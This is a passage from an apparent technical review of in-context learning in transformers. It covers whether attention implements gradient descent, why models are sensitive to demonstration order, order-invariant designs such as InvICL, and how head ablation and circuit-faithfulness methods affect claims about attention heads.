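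### Attention as a form of fine-tuning

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, extended the account to pretrained language models. They dropped the softmax from the attention formula and rewrote what the demonstrations add to a head's output:

$$\sum_i v_i\,(k_i\cdot q) = \Big(\sum_i v_i k_i^{\top}\Big)\, q = \Delta W\, q$$

The sum in brackets, which runs over the demonstration tokens, looks like a change to a weight matrix. Gradient descent on a linear layer also produces a sum of this form, with error signals in place of the values. But any head without a softmax can be rewritten this way, including one that makes the answer worse, and its values don't have to be the errors of some loss. Evidence that the head performs gradient descent therefore has to come from experiments.

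Dai and colleagues fine-tuned the key and value matrices of two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, on the same demonstrations that they used in prompts. On six classification datasets, in-context learning correctly answered 86% and 89% of the queries that fine-tuning had corrected. Some of this overlap is expected, because in-context learning averaged about 76% accuracy across the datasets. The two methods also changed the attention outputs in somewhat similar directions, with average cosines of 0.19 and 0.23, compared with almost zero for random changes.

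*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) casts doubt on such similarities. After correcting the measures used in earlier work, it found higher similarity scores in untrained models than in trained ones. A high score therefore doesn't show that a model has learned to imitate fine-tuning. The two processes also differ in structure, because a layer's update in fine-tuning depends on the layers above it, which have not yet run when a forward pass reaches that layer. A version of gradient descent without this dependence gave mixed results.

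Dai and colleagues fine-tuned on one demonstration at a time, in the order of the prompt, in a single pass. That procedure can give different results for different orders, so their version of the gradient-descent account never implied order invariance.

### Comparing the order sensitivity of the two

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, used order to argue against the gradient-descent account. If in-context learning and some algorithm give the same output for every prompt, then reordering the demonstrations must change both outputs by the same amount. Gradient descent on the whole batch of demonstrations gives the same result in every order, but language models don't, so in-context learning can't be equivalent to it. Li and colleagues found order effects in every model family they tested, so the premise that language models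 are sensitive to order still holds for newer models.

Shen and colleagues also measured the difference in LLaMA-7B, a first-generation Llama model, on AG News. They put eight demonstrations in ten random orders and recorded the probability of every token in the vocabulary. They calculated how much each token's probability varied across the orders and combined these figures into one score. For comparison, they fine-tuned the model on the same demonstrations with gradient descent and two variants: stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights after each small batch, and Adam, which also adjusts the step size for each weight.

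In-context learning was much more sensitive to order than any of the fine-tuned models. The result was similar with batches of one, two or four demonstrations, and in Qwen-7B and GPT-J. It also held when the researchers fine-tuned only the value matrix of one layer, as a stand-in for the smaller model that the account describes. They chose that matrix based on earlier work and acknowledge that they could not search every possible part of the model.

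The hypothesis they set out to refute requires equivalence for any pretrained transformer and any well-defined task, so a single counterexample is enough. They concede that a weaker version, restricted to certain tasks or numbers of demonstrations, might be more reasonable.

### Updating on one demonstration at a time

The natural reply is that the transformer performs online gradient descent, which updates the weights after each example instead of after the whole batch. The simplest case has an input of 1 in every demonstration. With the loss $\frac12(w-y)^2$, each update moves the weight a fraction $\eta$ of the way to the latest label:

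$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,(y - w)$$

Suppose the weight starts at zero and $\eta$ is 0.5. If the labels come in the order 1, 0, the weight moves to 0.5 and then to 0.25. If they come in the order 0, 1, it stays at zero and then moves to 0.5. One step on the average loss gives 0.25 in both orders. Online descent therefore gives a higher prediction when the 1 comes last, which is a recency bias.

Akyürek and colleagues' construction updates on one example at a time, so it also allows order effects. Shen and colleagues acknowledge this but report that in-context learning was still much more sensitive to order than SGD and Adam. Their comparison isn't a fair test of online descent, though, because they fine-tuned for 200 passes and measured only every 20. Repeated passes can remove most of the order effect that one pass produces.

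The earlier two-demonstration example for the causal mask (labels +1 for A and −1 for B, a similarity of 0.5 to each other and 0.8 to the query) shows how quickly repeated passes can shrink the effect of order. With a step size of 1, one online pass gives a prediction of −0.4 in the order AB and +0.4 in the order BA. The predictions are −0.1 and +0.1 after two passes, and −0.025 and +0.025 after three. A model with seven billion parameters can probably fit eight news articles, so 20 passes could shrink the effect of order in a similar way. The relevant comparison would have been a single pass, as in Dai and colleagues' experiment.

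The fine-tuned models were also poor classifiers. After training on eight demonstrations, LLaMA-7B scored 42% on AG News and 49% on SST-2. Its low order sensitivity may therefore be weak evidence about an algorithm that learns the task well.

### Why a causal mask can lead to online descent

Ding and colleagues explain how online descent could arise in a transformer. They prove that as the number of their simplified attention layers grows, the predictions converge to the least-squares solution with full attention among the demonstrations, but to the result of one pass of online descent through them with a causal mask.

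This is the prediction for the query in the same example as layers accumulate, with each layer's update as in the earlier calculation:

| Layers | Full attention, either order | Mask, order AB | Mask, order BA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.10 | +0.10 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.20 | +0.20 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.28 | +0.28 |
| Limit | 0 | −0.40 | +0.40 |

The layers keep updating until the prediction at every demonstration equals its label, and the limit depends on what each position can attend to. In the order AB, A can attend only to itself, so it needs a coefficient of 1 to match its label of +1. At B, A contributes 1 × 0.5, so B needs a coefficient of −1.5 to bring the total to −1. The prediction for the query is therefore 0.8 × (1 − 1.5) = −0.4. With full attention, B also affects A's coefficient, and the coefficients settle at 2 and −2, which cancel at the query.

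In general, each online update has a step size of $1/\lVert x\rVert^2$, just large enough to fit the latest demonstration exactly. This step size does not shrink as the number of demonstrations grows. If two demonstrations have the same input but different labels, the later label replaces the earlier one.

Ding and colleagues tested the theory on noiseless regression with 16-dimensional inputs. With 40 demonstrations and hand-chosen weights, the masked model's squared error on new queries stayed above 0.1, while the error with full attention kept falling as they added layers. The masked model needed more than 100 demonstrations to get below 0.01. It did worse still when the inputs had a non-zero mean. A non-zero mean makes the inputs more alike, so each update disturbs more of what the model learned from earlier updates.

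They then trained ordinary 24-layer transformers with softmax attention on the same kind of problem:

| Trained model | Full attention among demonstrations | Causal mask |
|---|---|---|
| All layers share weights | 0.0086 | 0.19 |
| Each layer has its own weights | 0.0025 | 0.016 |

The entries are mean squared errors. Always predicting zero would give about 5.3. The mask raised the error in both cases, but with separate weights for each layer, the masked model did much better than the hand-built one. The trained model evidently uses a better method than the construction's online descent, which fits Akyürek and colleagues' finding that deep masked models come close to least squares. Ding and colleagues also shuffled the demonstrations during training. This lowered the masked models' error, though models with full attention generally still had lower error.

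In *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023), LSTMs trained on regression fitted recent examples better than early ones, as online gradient descent does. Transformers did so less. The paper's proposed explanation is that an LSTM has limited memory and must learn roughly as it goes, whereas a transformer need not work online because attention can return to any earlier example.

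### Recency, primacy and the choice of step size

With a fixed step size and identical inputs, online descent weights the label of demonstration $i$ out of $n$ by $\eta(1-\eta)^{n-i}$. If $\eta$ is 0.5 and there are eight demonstrations, the last label has a weight of 1/2 and the first has 1/256. The account therefore predicts order sensitivity in which the first demonstration matters least.

This agrees with the recency bias of many models but not with their primacy bias. Pham and colleagues found that the first demonstration had more influence than the last on which prompts had similar final vectors. When the inputs resemble one another, online descent with a fixed step can't explain that result. Another mechanism might cause the primacy bias, and online descent would then explain only part of the order effect.

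The step size could also change from one demonstration to the next, but then the account can fit almost anything. These are the weights that three labels receive under different step sizes, again with identical inputs:

| Step sizes | First label | Second label | Third label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1, 1/2, 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1, 1/3, 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

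The second row is a running average, which shows that an algorithm can process demonstrations one at a time and still be insensitive to order. The third row reproduces the U-shaped pattern, but a good fit is not evidence for online descent if researchers choose the step sizes after seeing the data.

### Implicit weight updates in more recent work

Later papers describe the effect of context as a change to the weights of an MLP. Suppose the vector entering the MLP's first matrix $W$ is $a$ without the context and $a + \delta$ with it. Then

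$$W(a+\delta) = \Big(W + \frac{W\delta\, a^{\top}}{\lVert a\rVert^2}\Big)\,a$$

so adding the context has the same effect on this vector as changing $W$. *Learning without training* (2025) adds the tokens of the context one at a time and shows that the resulting sequence of weight changes resembles online gradient descent, with tokens as the data points and a loss that changes at every step. Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extend the result to every position in the sequence, later blocks and more realistic layers. They checked it on simple regression tasks and describe validation on large models as a possibility for the future.

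These results come closer to real transformers than the linear-attention results do, but they are weak evidence that a model learns by gradient descent, because the equation above holds for any $W$, $a \neq 0$ and $\delta$, whether or not the context helps the model. *Learning without training* acknowledges that the reformulation is algebraic and that an ordinary context provides no task or objective to compare the reformulation with.

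The resemblance to online descent doesn't imply order sensitivity either. The weight change after the last token depends only on the full context's effect on the vector entering the MLP. If attention produced the same vector for every order, the final weights would be the same too, even though the intermediate weights would differ.

### Making a sequential account testable

Shen and colleagues' argument rules out exact equivalence between in-context learning and batch gradient descent, and it also limits how closely one can approximate the other. An order-insensitive algorithm gives the same margin for every order, so if two orders of the same demonstrations give the model margins one nat apart, the algorithm must be off by at least half a nat on one of them. Shuffling often moved Qwen3-4B's margin by more than that in Gao and Gao's experiment, so batch descent would be a poor approximation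 there. Where order effects are small, as Chlon and colleagues found for Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU, batch descent could still be a good approximation.

A sequential account is harder to refute because it can predict many kinds of order effects. To test it, researchers would have to fix the step size, or a rule for setting it, on one set of prompts and then predict the model's output for each order of the examples in new prompts. Predicting an average preference for recent labels is not enough, since an attention head that favors later positions would produce the same preference.

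Researchers could separate these explanations by varying how similar two demonstrations are to each other and measuring the order effect. The demonstrations should have opposite labels and match the query equally well, and that match should stay constant throughout. In Ding and colleagues' limit, swapping the demonstrations changes the prediction in proportion to their similarity to each other. A head that simply favours later labels would produce the same order effect however similar they are, because its attention depends on how well each demonstration matches the query, not on how well they match each other. Researchers would have to decide beforehand which layer's vectors to use for the similarities.

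Another test could use the probability that a causal model assigns to each label at the arrow before it in the foo/bar prompt. Online descent implies that each label should change later predictions in proportion to the model's error at that arrow, so a label the model already expected should have little effect. Researchers could end the prompt after each demonstration in turn, add the same query, and check whether the change in the model's prediction is proportional to its error on the demonstration just added. Recency should persist in long prompts if the model corrects a constant fraction of the error each time, but the order effect should fade if that fraction shrinks like the steps of a running average.

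## Whether order sensitivity is forced by the architecture or left by training

If demonstrations are independent, neither Bayesian inference nor gradient descent on the whole batch depends on their order. Language models' answers do depend on it, and researchers disagree about why. In *Rethinking Invariance in In-Context Learning*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025) attribute this mainly to the models' left-to-right design and note that positional encodings add to it. Other researchers have trained transformers that have the same design but give nearly the same answers when their examples are reordered, which suggests that a left-to-right model can learn to ignore order.

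Both sides can accept that a transformer with neither a causal mask nor positional encodings would show no order effect. They disagree about whether a model with these features must be sensitive to order, or is sensitive only because training never removed the effect.

### An architecture that ignores order by design

A model that gives the same answer to every prompt is perfectly insensitive to order, so invariance alone is not worth much. Fang and colleagues' method, InvICL, aims to keep two other properties as well:

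- No information leakage. When the model predicts a demonstration's label, the prediction must not depend on that label. Causal models meet this condition automatically, so they can learn from every label in a training prompt and not just the last.
- Interdependence. The vectors for each demonstration should be able to draw on the other demonstrations.

Earlier designs lack at least one of three properties

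, namely order invariance, freedom from label leakage, and interdependence among demonstrations. Ordinary causal attention doesn't leak labels, but it is sensitive to order, and each demonstration can draw only on earlier ones. Prefix models use full attention among the demonstrations, which leaks the labels. A third group of methods encodes each demonstration separately, which gives invariance without leakage but prevents demonstrations from drawing on one another.

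Fang and colleagues prove that no single attention mask can treat all demonstrations alike, let them use one another as context, and keep each demonstration's label from leaking back to it. Only three patterns treat every demonstration alike. Each demonstration can attend only to itself, only to the others, or to all of them, including itself. In the last two patterns, demonstrations attend to each other, so after two layers one demonstration's label can return to it through another. The first pattern prevents this leak, but its demonstrations can't use one another as context.

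InvICL avoids this by writing the demonstrations twice:

1. In the first copy, each demonstration attends only to itself.
2. In the second copy, each demonstration attends to itself and to the first copies of all the others. It can't attend to its own first copy, which contains its label.
3. The query attends to the second copies.

The position numbers restart at every demonstration, so they don't reveal the order either.

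### How InvICL compares with other designs

Fang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, a 762-million-parameter model from 2019, with each design. They drew on 142 tasks and used eight demonstrations per prompt. PCW, SAICL and BatchICL all encode the demonstrations separately. BatchICL goes furthest, running one prompt per demonstration and merging the resulting vectors. The scores are averages over seven ways of dividing the tasks between training and testing:

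| Design | Invariant | All test tasks | Test tasks from unseen domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary causal | no | 41.9 | 43.6 |
| Causal, no positional encodings | no | 37.0 | 35.8 |
| Prefix | yes | 39.4 | 40.1 |
| PCW | yes | 38.1 | 42.0 |
| SAICL | yes | 41.4 | 40.8 |
| BatchICL | yes | 30.7 | 29.3 |
| InvICL | yes | 42.4 | 48.4 |

Across all test tasks, InvICL scores half a point higher than the ordinary model, a difference smaller than the margin of error reported for either score. In unseen domains it scores 4.8 points higher, but more than 70% of that difference comes from two of the seven divisions. The other invariant designs all score below the ordinary model.

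The change of attention mask is a likelier cause of the prefix model's low score than leakage, which Fang and colleagues blame. GPT-2 learned its weights under a causal mask and had only a short fine-tuning run to adapt to a different one. When Ding and colleagues pretrained matched pairs of models from scratch, the prefix model did better than the causal one at the largest size. Leakage also doesn't fit the experiment well, because the training loss covered only the query's label, which no demonstration could leak.

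Leakage could matter more in their regression experiments, where they trained each design from scratch. InvICL learned fastest. It also did best on prompts with more than the 40 examples used in training, where the ordinary causal model came second, ahead of the prefix model.

### What removing the sensitivity proves

Fang and colleagues also changed the mask and the position numbers separately, fine-tuning GPT-2 Large each time. They measured how often a random reordering changed the model's prediction:

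| Change to the model | Score | Predictions changed by reordering |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4 | 25% |
| Position numbers restart | 38.4 | 30% |
| InvICL's mask | 44.8 | 10% |
| Both | 45.1 | 0% |

With both changes, the model performs the same computation for every order, so it would score 0% even with random weights. That score therefore doesn't show that every model with a mask and encodings will be sensitive to order, which is what "forced by the architecture" would mean.

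The two middle rows better show how much the mask and the encodings each contribute. Restarting the position numbers under the causal mask didn't reduce the sensitivity, while changing the mask cut it by more than half. Chlon and colleagues found nearly the opposite in Qwen2.5-7B, where restarting the position numbers removed most of the variance with the causal mask in place. The measures differ, since one counts changed answers and the other tracks probabilities. Restarting the positions also lowered GPT-2 Large's accuracy by five points, and a model with smaller margins changes its answers more easily. Still, the relative contributions of the mask and the encodings may differ from model to model.

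A causal model can in principle be insensitive to order despite its mask, if its weights make each demonstration ignore the earlier ones and make the last token collect from all the labels without regard to position. But the demonstrations could then no longer draw on one another, and Bakalova and colleagues found that Gemma-2 2B lost much of its accuracy on two of five tasks when they cut the paths between demonstrations. The last token can attend to every demonstration, so it could do some of the comparison itself, but probably not all of it. A model trained only to predict text may therefore keep these paths because they lower its loss, along with the order effects that come with them.

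The 25% in the first row supports the architectural explanation. Fine-tuning drew the demonstrations at random from each task, so their order carried no information, yet a quarter of the ordinary model's predictions still changed with the order. It is unclear how much fine-tuning reduced this sensitivity, because there is no figure for the model before fine-tuning. A model that scores 43 also makes many predictions by a narrow margin, which a small order effect can reverse.

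### A causal model trained for Bayesian prediction

In *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning*, Zhu, Oermann and Cho (2026) trained a small GPT-2-style model from scratch on artificial prediction problems. The model had eight layers, a full causal mask and rotary encodings. Each prompt began with 20 datasets of 50 points from related problems and ended with points from the target problem. A Bayesian would use the related datasets to judge what kind of problem to expect, but ignore their order.

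For 60 test cases with binary labels, Zhu and colleagues reordered this material ten times and compared the predictions by their KL divergence, averaged over both directions:

| Comparison | Average divergence |
|---|---|
| Between orders of the related datasets | 0.0002 |
| Between orders of the points within datasets | 0.0001 |
| Between the model and the Bayesian answer | 0.005 |

For a binary label, a divergence of 0.0002 means the probabilities differ by at most about one percentage point. In a related test, replacing the 20 datasets with new ones of the same kind made the predictions diverge by 0.0014, or at most about 2.6 points. Reordering thus had a clearly smaller effect than changing the data, whereas Li and colleagues found the two effects almost equal in language models.

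This is good evidence that a causal mask and positional encodings don't force a large order effect. It is less clear how far the result applies to demonstrations in a prompt, because nearly all of the reordered points came from the related datasets. Those points have limited influence once the model has 20 points from the target problem, so reordering them was unlikely to change the answer much.

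Learned stability may also fail outside the training range. Zhu and colleagues trained another model on prompts with at most ten related datasets. Replacing the datasets with new ones changed its predictions by 0.0016 when there were ten, but by 0.035 when there were twenty. They did not test reordering with twenty datasets, so this evidence is only suggestive. An invariant mask would still guarantee order invariance at that length, although the predictions could be just as bad.

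They also built a version that treats the related datasets as an unordered set, and compared it with the causal version on temperature records. With training data from all of 2019, the causal version did better on new samples from that year, with an average log loss of −2.33 against −2.18 (lower is better). When both were trained on the first half of the year and tested on the second, the causal version did much worse, with a loss of 7.13 against −0.20. Zhu and colleagues suggest that it relied on patterns in the order or content of the datasets that no longer held. But the two versions also performed differently when the prompt contained no related datasets, so invariance to order can't be the only difference between them.

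### The same mask with two kinds of training

A neural process is a network that predicts values at new points from a set of observed ones. The usual transformer version has full attention among the observations and is exactly invariant to their order. *Incremental Transformer Neural Processes* (Mortimer, Diaconu and colleagues, 2026) adds a causal mask, which gives up this invariance but lets the model take in a new observation without recomputing the vectors for the old ones.

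They trained the masked model in two ways. In the first, it predicted a separate group of target points from a fixed set of observations. In the second, it predicted each point from the points before it, much as a language model predicts each token. They then shuffled the observations and measured how far the predictions for one order were from the average over many orders.

In curve-fitting problems with 8 or 128 observations, the second kind of training made the model less sensitive to order and improved its predictions. Its average performance on synthetic tabular data also varied less between orders. Both models had the same architecture, including the mask over the observations, so the training must account for the difference.

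The mask also had little effect on accuracy. After the second kind of training, the masked model's average log-likelihood was 0.002 below the invariant model's on curve fitting and 0.007 above it on the artificial tables. After the first kind, it was 0.013 below on curve fitting and 0.020 below on the tables.

Mortimer and colleagues emphasise instead that the masked model is about as close to Bayesian behaviour as the invariant one when data arrive one point at a time. That test compares the probabilities of whole sequences in different orders, and a model can fail it even if it ignores the order of its context. Suppose a model gives a 1 a probability of 0.5 at the start, 0.9 after a single 1 and 0.5 after a single 0. The sequence 1, 0 has probability 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, and the sequence 0, 1 has probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The model could still make identical predictions after either sequence.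 Similar scores on this test therefore don't show that the masked model is insensitive to the order of its context, and the shuffling results are better evidence of whether it is.

### Ignoring order in one task and using it in another

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, fine-tuned pretrained language models with 135 million to 14 billion parameters to predict people's choices in 160 psychology experiments. The transcripts they used contained 10.7 million choices. All of the models were causal transformers.

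Oh and Gobet tested for order sensitivity using two experiments. In one, people saw three objects at a time and chose the odd one out. The trials were independent, so the order of a person's earlier trials should not affect the next prediction. In the other, people chose between rewards at different times, and each offer depended on the previous answer, so shuffling the trials produces a sequence that could never have occurred. For each prediction, they shuffled the earlier trials 50 times and measured the variance in the probability of each response.

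The fine-tuned models' variance was close to zero in the first experiment, but their predictions depended on the order in the second. Oh and Gobet conclude that the models learned where order matters.

The contrast supports them, but the low variance has another explanation. Someone's choice among three objects may depend mostly on those objects and hardly at all on earlier trials. A model that ignored the earlier trials would pass the test without having learned anything about order. Replacing the earlier trials with another person's would help to rule this out, since the prediction should change if the model uses them. Oh and Gobet showed that masking the content of the stimuli and feedback removes most of the models' accuracy in other experiments, but they masked the current trial as well as the earlier ones.

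The sensitivity in the second experiment is also ambiguous, because a model with an ordinary recency bias would react to shuffling too. Variance can also make an effect look smaller than it is, since a probability that typically moves by five percentage points between orders has a variance of only 0.0025. The result is a promising sign that pretrained language models can learn when to ignore order, but it rests on one experiment of each kind and needs repeating on more tasks.

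### Fine-tuning language models for consistency

The three sets of models learned from data in which ignoring order improved predictions, at least in some tasks. Xiang and colleagues trained for consistency directly. Their fine-tuning method, which doesn't need labelled data, adds two terms to the training objective. One brings together the vectors that the same demonstration produces at different positions, and the other penalises differences between the vectors for different orders of the same prompt.

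The training reduced order sensitivity in causal language models without changing the attention mask. The improvement held when the number or source of demonstrations differed from that in training, so the models had not just memorised the training prompts.

This shows that the architecture allows much less sensitivity than these models had after pretraining. Fine-tuning might compensate for an effect of the architecture, so the result doesn't prove that pretraining caused the sensitivity, just as InvICL doesn't prove that the mask did. GPT-2 Large still changed a quarter of its predictions after fine-tuning on randomly drawn demonstrations, and this contrast may come from the objective. An ordinary prediction loss never compares two orders of the same demonstrations, so it discourages order effects only when they make the target label less probable.

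More training doesn't automatically correct the components behind the order effect. Gao and Gao predicted that briefly fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on prompts with many demonstrations would change its brake heads, but those heads stayed the same and the model's dependence on its readers roughly tripled. The run used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them.

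The result counts against the idea that the brakes adjust quickly to the length of the prompts in training, but it is only weak evidence that the architecture forces order sensitivity. The mask contains no brake heads, so earlier training must have produced them. The run was also short, and strengthening the readers may have been an easier way to reduce the loss. The strength of the two groups of heads also doesn't show how often a new order would change an answer. The model could become more stable with the same brakes if the readers' contribution to the correct label grew.

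### Matched models that would settle it

The cleanest test would be to pretrain models from scratch that differ in one respect only, then give them the same demonstrations in many orders. Three comparisons are needed:

- Only the mask differs. Ding and colleagues' matched pairs already have this form.
- Only the positional encoding differs. One model numbers positions through the whole prompt, and the other restarts at each demonstration. Both would need training text with marked demonstrations, so that the second model learns with the numbering it will have in the test.
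- Only the exposure to reordering differs. Both models receive the same sets of demonstrations equally often during pretraining. One always receives a set in the same order, and the other receives it in a new order each time.

Exposing a causal model to reordering during training should make little difference if the architecture forces the sensitivity, but should bring the model close to one that is invariant by design if training is what leaves the sensitivity in place. The result could also depend on how the mask, position encoding and exposure interact. In Fang and colleagues' experiment, neither the mask nor the position numbers alone accounted for the whole effect, so it would be worth training models with all eight combinations of the three factors.

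Each combination would need several training runs. The researchers should report the spread of the margin across orders as well as the number of changed answers, because a model could otherwise appear more stable only because it is more confident. The test prompts should also include unfamiliar tasks and more demonstrations than any training prompt contained. A causal model that learned to ignore order during training might not ignore it on these prompts, whereas an invariant mask with restarted positions still guarantees the same answer in every order.

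## Whether a few heads or many are responsible

Studies differ on how many biased heads matter. Yu and Ananiadou made Llama-7B answer "bar" almost every time by removing six heads, and Zhou and colleagues raised average accuracy on six tasks by masking the same eight heads in all of them. But Gao and Gao counted about ninety readers and two dozen brakes in Qwen3-4B, and removing any one of them changed little.

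The same model could produce both kinds of result. If ninety heads contribute to a nearly balanced answer, removing six that favour foo can reverse the answer, even though the other eighty-four also contributed. The disagreement is whether a few heads cause most of a bias or are just a convenient place to correct it.

### How much one head can add

Gao and Gao's argument for large populations starts from a limit on what head $i$ can add directly to the margin:

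$$\text{contribution}_i \le \frac{m_i\,\lVert W_{OV}^{(i)}\,\Delta v\rVert\,\lVert w\rVert}{\rho}$$

Here $m_i$ is the share of the head's attention that goes to the label tokens, and $\Delta v$ is the difference between the two labels' vectors at those tokens. $W_{OV}^{(i)}$ combines the head's value and output matrices, $w$ is the direction that separates the two labels in the unembedding, and $\rho$ is the scale of the final residual stream.

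In Qwen3-4B, no head directly added more than 0.2 nats to the margin, so a margin of 1.3 nats would need at least seven heads. A 1.3-nat change between two prompts needs only four, because a head can go from +0.2 to −0.2. Four heads could also be enough for the average margin on the twelve-demonstration prompts, which is 0.68 nats. The bound therefore rules out a single responsible head, but a few heads could still be responsible.

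The measured contributions are better evidence that many heads are responsible. When the query changes class, the margin moves by 1.33 nats. Fourteen heads account for half of the heads' total direct contribution to that change, and 46 account for 80%. In SmolLM3, the corresponding numbers are 8 and 45. A related prediction got only weak support. Removing the seven late heads with the largest direct contributions was predicted to cause a drop of 0.3 to 0.5 nats, but the measured drop was 0.16 nats, with an interval that included zero.

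The bound also doesn't cover indirect effects. The two heads that encode the query's class account for 0.53 of the 1.33 nats, but when Gao and Gao held the later attention queries and MLPs at their original values, only 0.01 remained. A head can therefore have a large effect by changing what later heads do. Other steps are also concentrated in a few heads. In Qwen, groups of heads share their values, and three of the 72 groups account for about half of the effect of exchanging the labels. In SmolLM3, three heads account for most of the order effect. Whether a few heads or many are responsible seems to vary with the step and the model.

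Limited output does not seem to be the only reason for using many readers, because amplifying a few did not fully replace the rest. Gao and Gao doubled the output of three readers, which raised the margin by 0.40 nats on prompts with labels such as zorp and quil. They then removed seventeen other readers, which lowered the margin by 0.89 nats. Amplifying the three fourfold recovered about half of that loss. With labels such as foo and bar, it recovered only 0.06 of the 0.50 nats lost, and amplifying them eightfold made the result worse.

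Gao and Gao conclude that the other readers carry information that the three lack. This is hard to reconcile with their claim elsewhere that output strength alone forces the model to use a population. However, eightfold amplification also damaged the model when all its readers were in place, so some of the failure may come from giving later layers unusually large inputs.

### Removing heads singly and together

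These are the changes in the margin, in nats, when Gao and Gao removed heads from prompts with twelve demonstrations:

| Heads | Largest effect of one head | All removed together | Same number of random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 20 readers | −0.09 | −0.74 | +0.02 |
| Qwen3-4B, 24 brakes | +0.13 | +1.39 | +0.22 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 20 readers | −0.09 | −0.56 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 24 brakes | +0.12 | +1.90 | +0.12 |

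Llama's brakes have almost no effect individually, so a study that removed heads only one at a time could have concluded that Llama has no brakes. Of the 288 heads that Gao and Gao screened, 271 moved the margin by no more than 0.03 nats. Some of the other 17 are readers, so the separate effects of the 24 brakes probably add up to much less than 1.90 nats.

The effects of removing heads individually can differ in total from the effect of removing them together, because each head's effect depends on which others are present. In layers 22 and 23 of Qwen, removing all the heads outside the named circuit worsened performance by 0.36 nats, while the effects of removing them individually summed to a worsening of 0.01. Removing some heads improved performance when done alone but not once the others were gone. Similarly, when Jiao and colleagues removed heads that attend heavily to one demonstration,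 later heads became less susceptible to a wrong demonstration.

The finding that no single head is necessary has therefore been shown only for the intact model. A head might become necessary once others are removed, which Gao and Gao did not test. The number of readers may also grow with model size. The largest reader accounts for 22% of the margin in Qwen3-0.6B and 15% in Qwen3-8B, and one or two readers were enough in the 3.4-million-parameter models that Gao and Gao trained from scratch.

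A ranking of heads also needs testing on new prompts. Suppose that none of 288 heads has any effect, but measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.03 nats. The 24 highest measured effects would still add up to about 1.3 nats, although the expected effect of those heads on new prompts would be zero. Gao and Gao guard against this by checking on fresh prompts, but those prompts use the same pools of sentences and the same layout, so the checks don't show that the heads do the same job with other sentences or layouts.

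### What takes the place of a removed head

Yu and Ananiadou replaced a head's output with zero, while Gao and Gao mostly used an average. This choice can determine whether ablation reveals a head's bias. Suppose a head adds 0.3 nats to whichever label comes last. If foo comes last in every prompt in the averaging set, the average also adds 0.3 nats to foo, so replacing the head's output with the average changes nothing. If foo and bar come last equally often, the average favours neither, and the ablation removes the bias. Replacing the output with zero removes the bias in both cases, but it also removes any constant part of the output that later layers rely on.

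*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) examines a tiny transformer whose weights implement a known program, which calculates what proportion of the preceding characters are x's. One connection supplies only the positions of the tokens. Setting that connection to zero breaks the program, but replacing its activation with one from another input does no harm, because the positions are the same for every input. Whether the connection counts as part of the circuit therefore depends on the ablation method, and a study of order that replaced activations only with averages or with activations from other prompts could miss components that carry fixed positional information.

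The effect on published results can be large. An earlier study described a circuit in GPT-2 that completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". The circuit kept 87% of the model's preference for the right name when everything else was ablated. When Miller and colleagues varied the ablation method, the same circuit could score above 100% or below zero.

Even the order of averaging changes the result. If the model's margins on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are both 2, the circuit keeps 80% of the average margin. Averaging the percentages for each prompt, 50% and 200%, gives 125% instead.

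### A circuit that looked no better than random heads

Gao and Gao ran into the same problem when they tested whether their named heads were enough. They kept those heads and the late MLPs, and replaced every other head's output at the last arrow. These are the resulting margins on prompts with labels such as zorp and quil, with the second row calculated from the changes they report:

| Source of the replacement outputs | Intact model | Named heads kept | Random heads kept | No heads kept |
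|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over ordinary text (67 heads named) | 1.13 | −0.79 | −0.83 | −0.82 |
| Another task prompt with the same labels (79 heads named) | 1.14 | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.19 |

The circuit looked worthless when ordinary text was the reference. The heads' average outputs over ordinary text lie 2.5 times as far from their usual outputs as their averages over the task prompts do, and replacing about a thousand heads with these averages gave the late layers input unlike any they normally receive. The test could then no longer be used to distinguish a good set of heads from a bad one. The second row adds twelve heads to the circuit, but the change in reference more likely explains the improvement, since random heads and no heads also scored much higher.

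Gao and Gao's first attempt at a matched reference contained an error. They took the replacement outputs from the next prompt in the dataset, which had the same sentences with a different pair of labels. For arbitrary labels, these outputs supplied the correct grouping of the sentences, which helped the circuit. For meaningful labels, the next prompt had the two labels swapped, so the outputs supplied the opposite mapping. After they corrected the reference, the circuit's result on prompts with labels such as foo and bar went from 0.49 nats above the intact model to 0.28 below it.

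They later enlarged the circuit to 189 heads, about a sixth of the total. On the zorp and quil prompts, its margin was more than twice the intact model's, exceeding it by 1.26 nats. They consider this circuit complete because the remaining heads in the upper layers suppress the answer on balance. Leaving those heads out is a serious omission for explaining order sensitivity, since heads that suppress the answer can also counteract recency.

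A circuit for order sensitivity would have to reproduce the changes that shuffling causes on each prompt. Gao and Gao compared average margins, but a circuit can match its model on average and still differ from it on many individual prompts, as Miller and colleagues found for the GPT-2 circuit. Gao and Gao's test also replaced outputs only at the last arrow, so it can't show which heads make the contents of earlier label tokens depend on order.

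### Necessary, decodable, reversible and transferable

Even a reliable ablation doesn't show what a head does. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, separates four kinds of evidence:

- A head is necessary if removing it harms the behaviour.
- It is decodable if a simple classifier can read the task from its output.
- Its ablation is reversible if restoring its original output in the same prompt repairs the harm.
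- It is transferable if moving its output into another prompt makes the model do the first prompt's task there.

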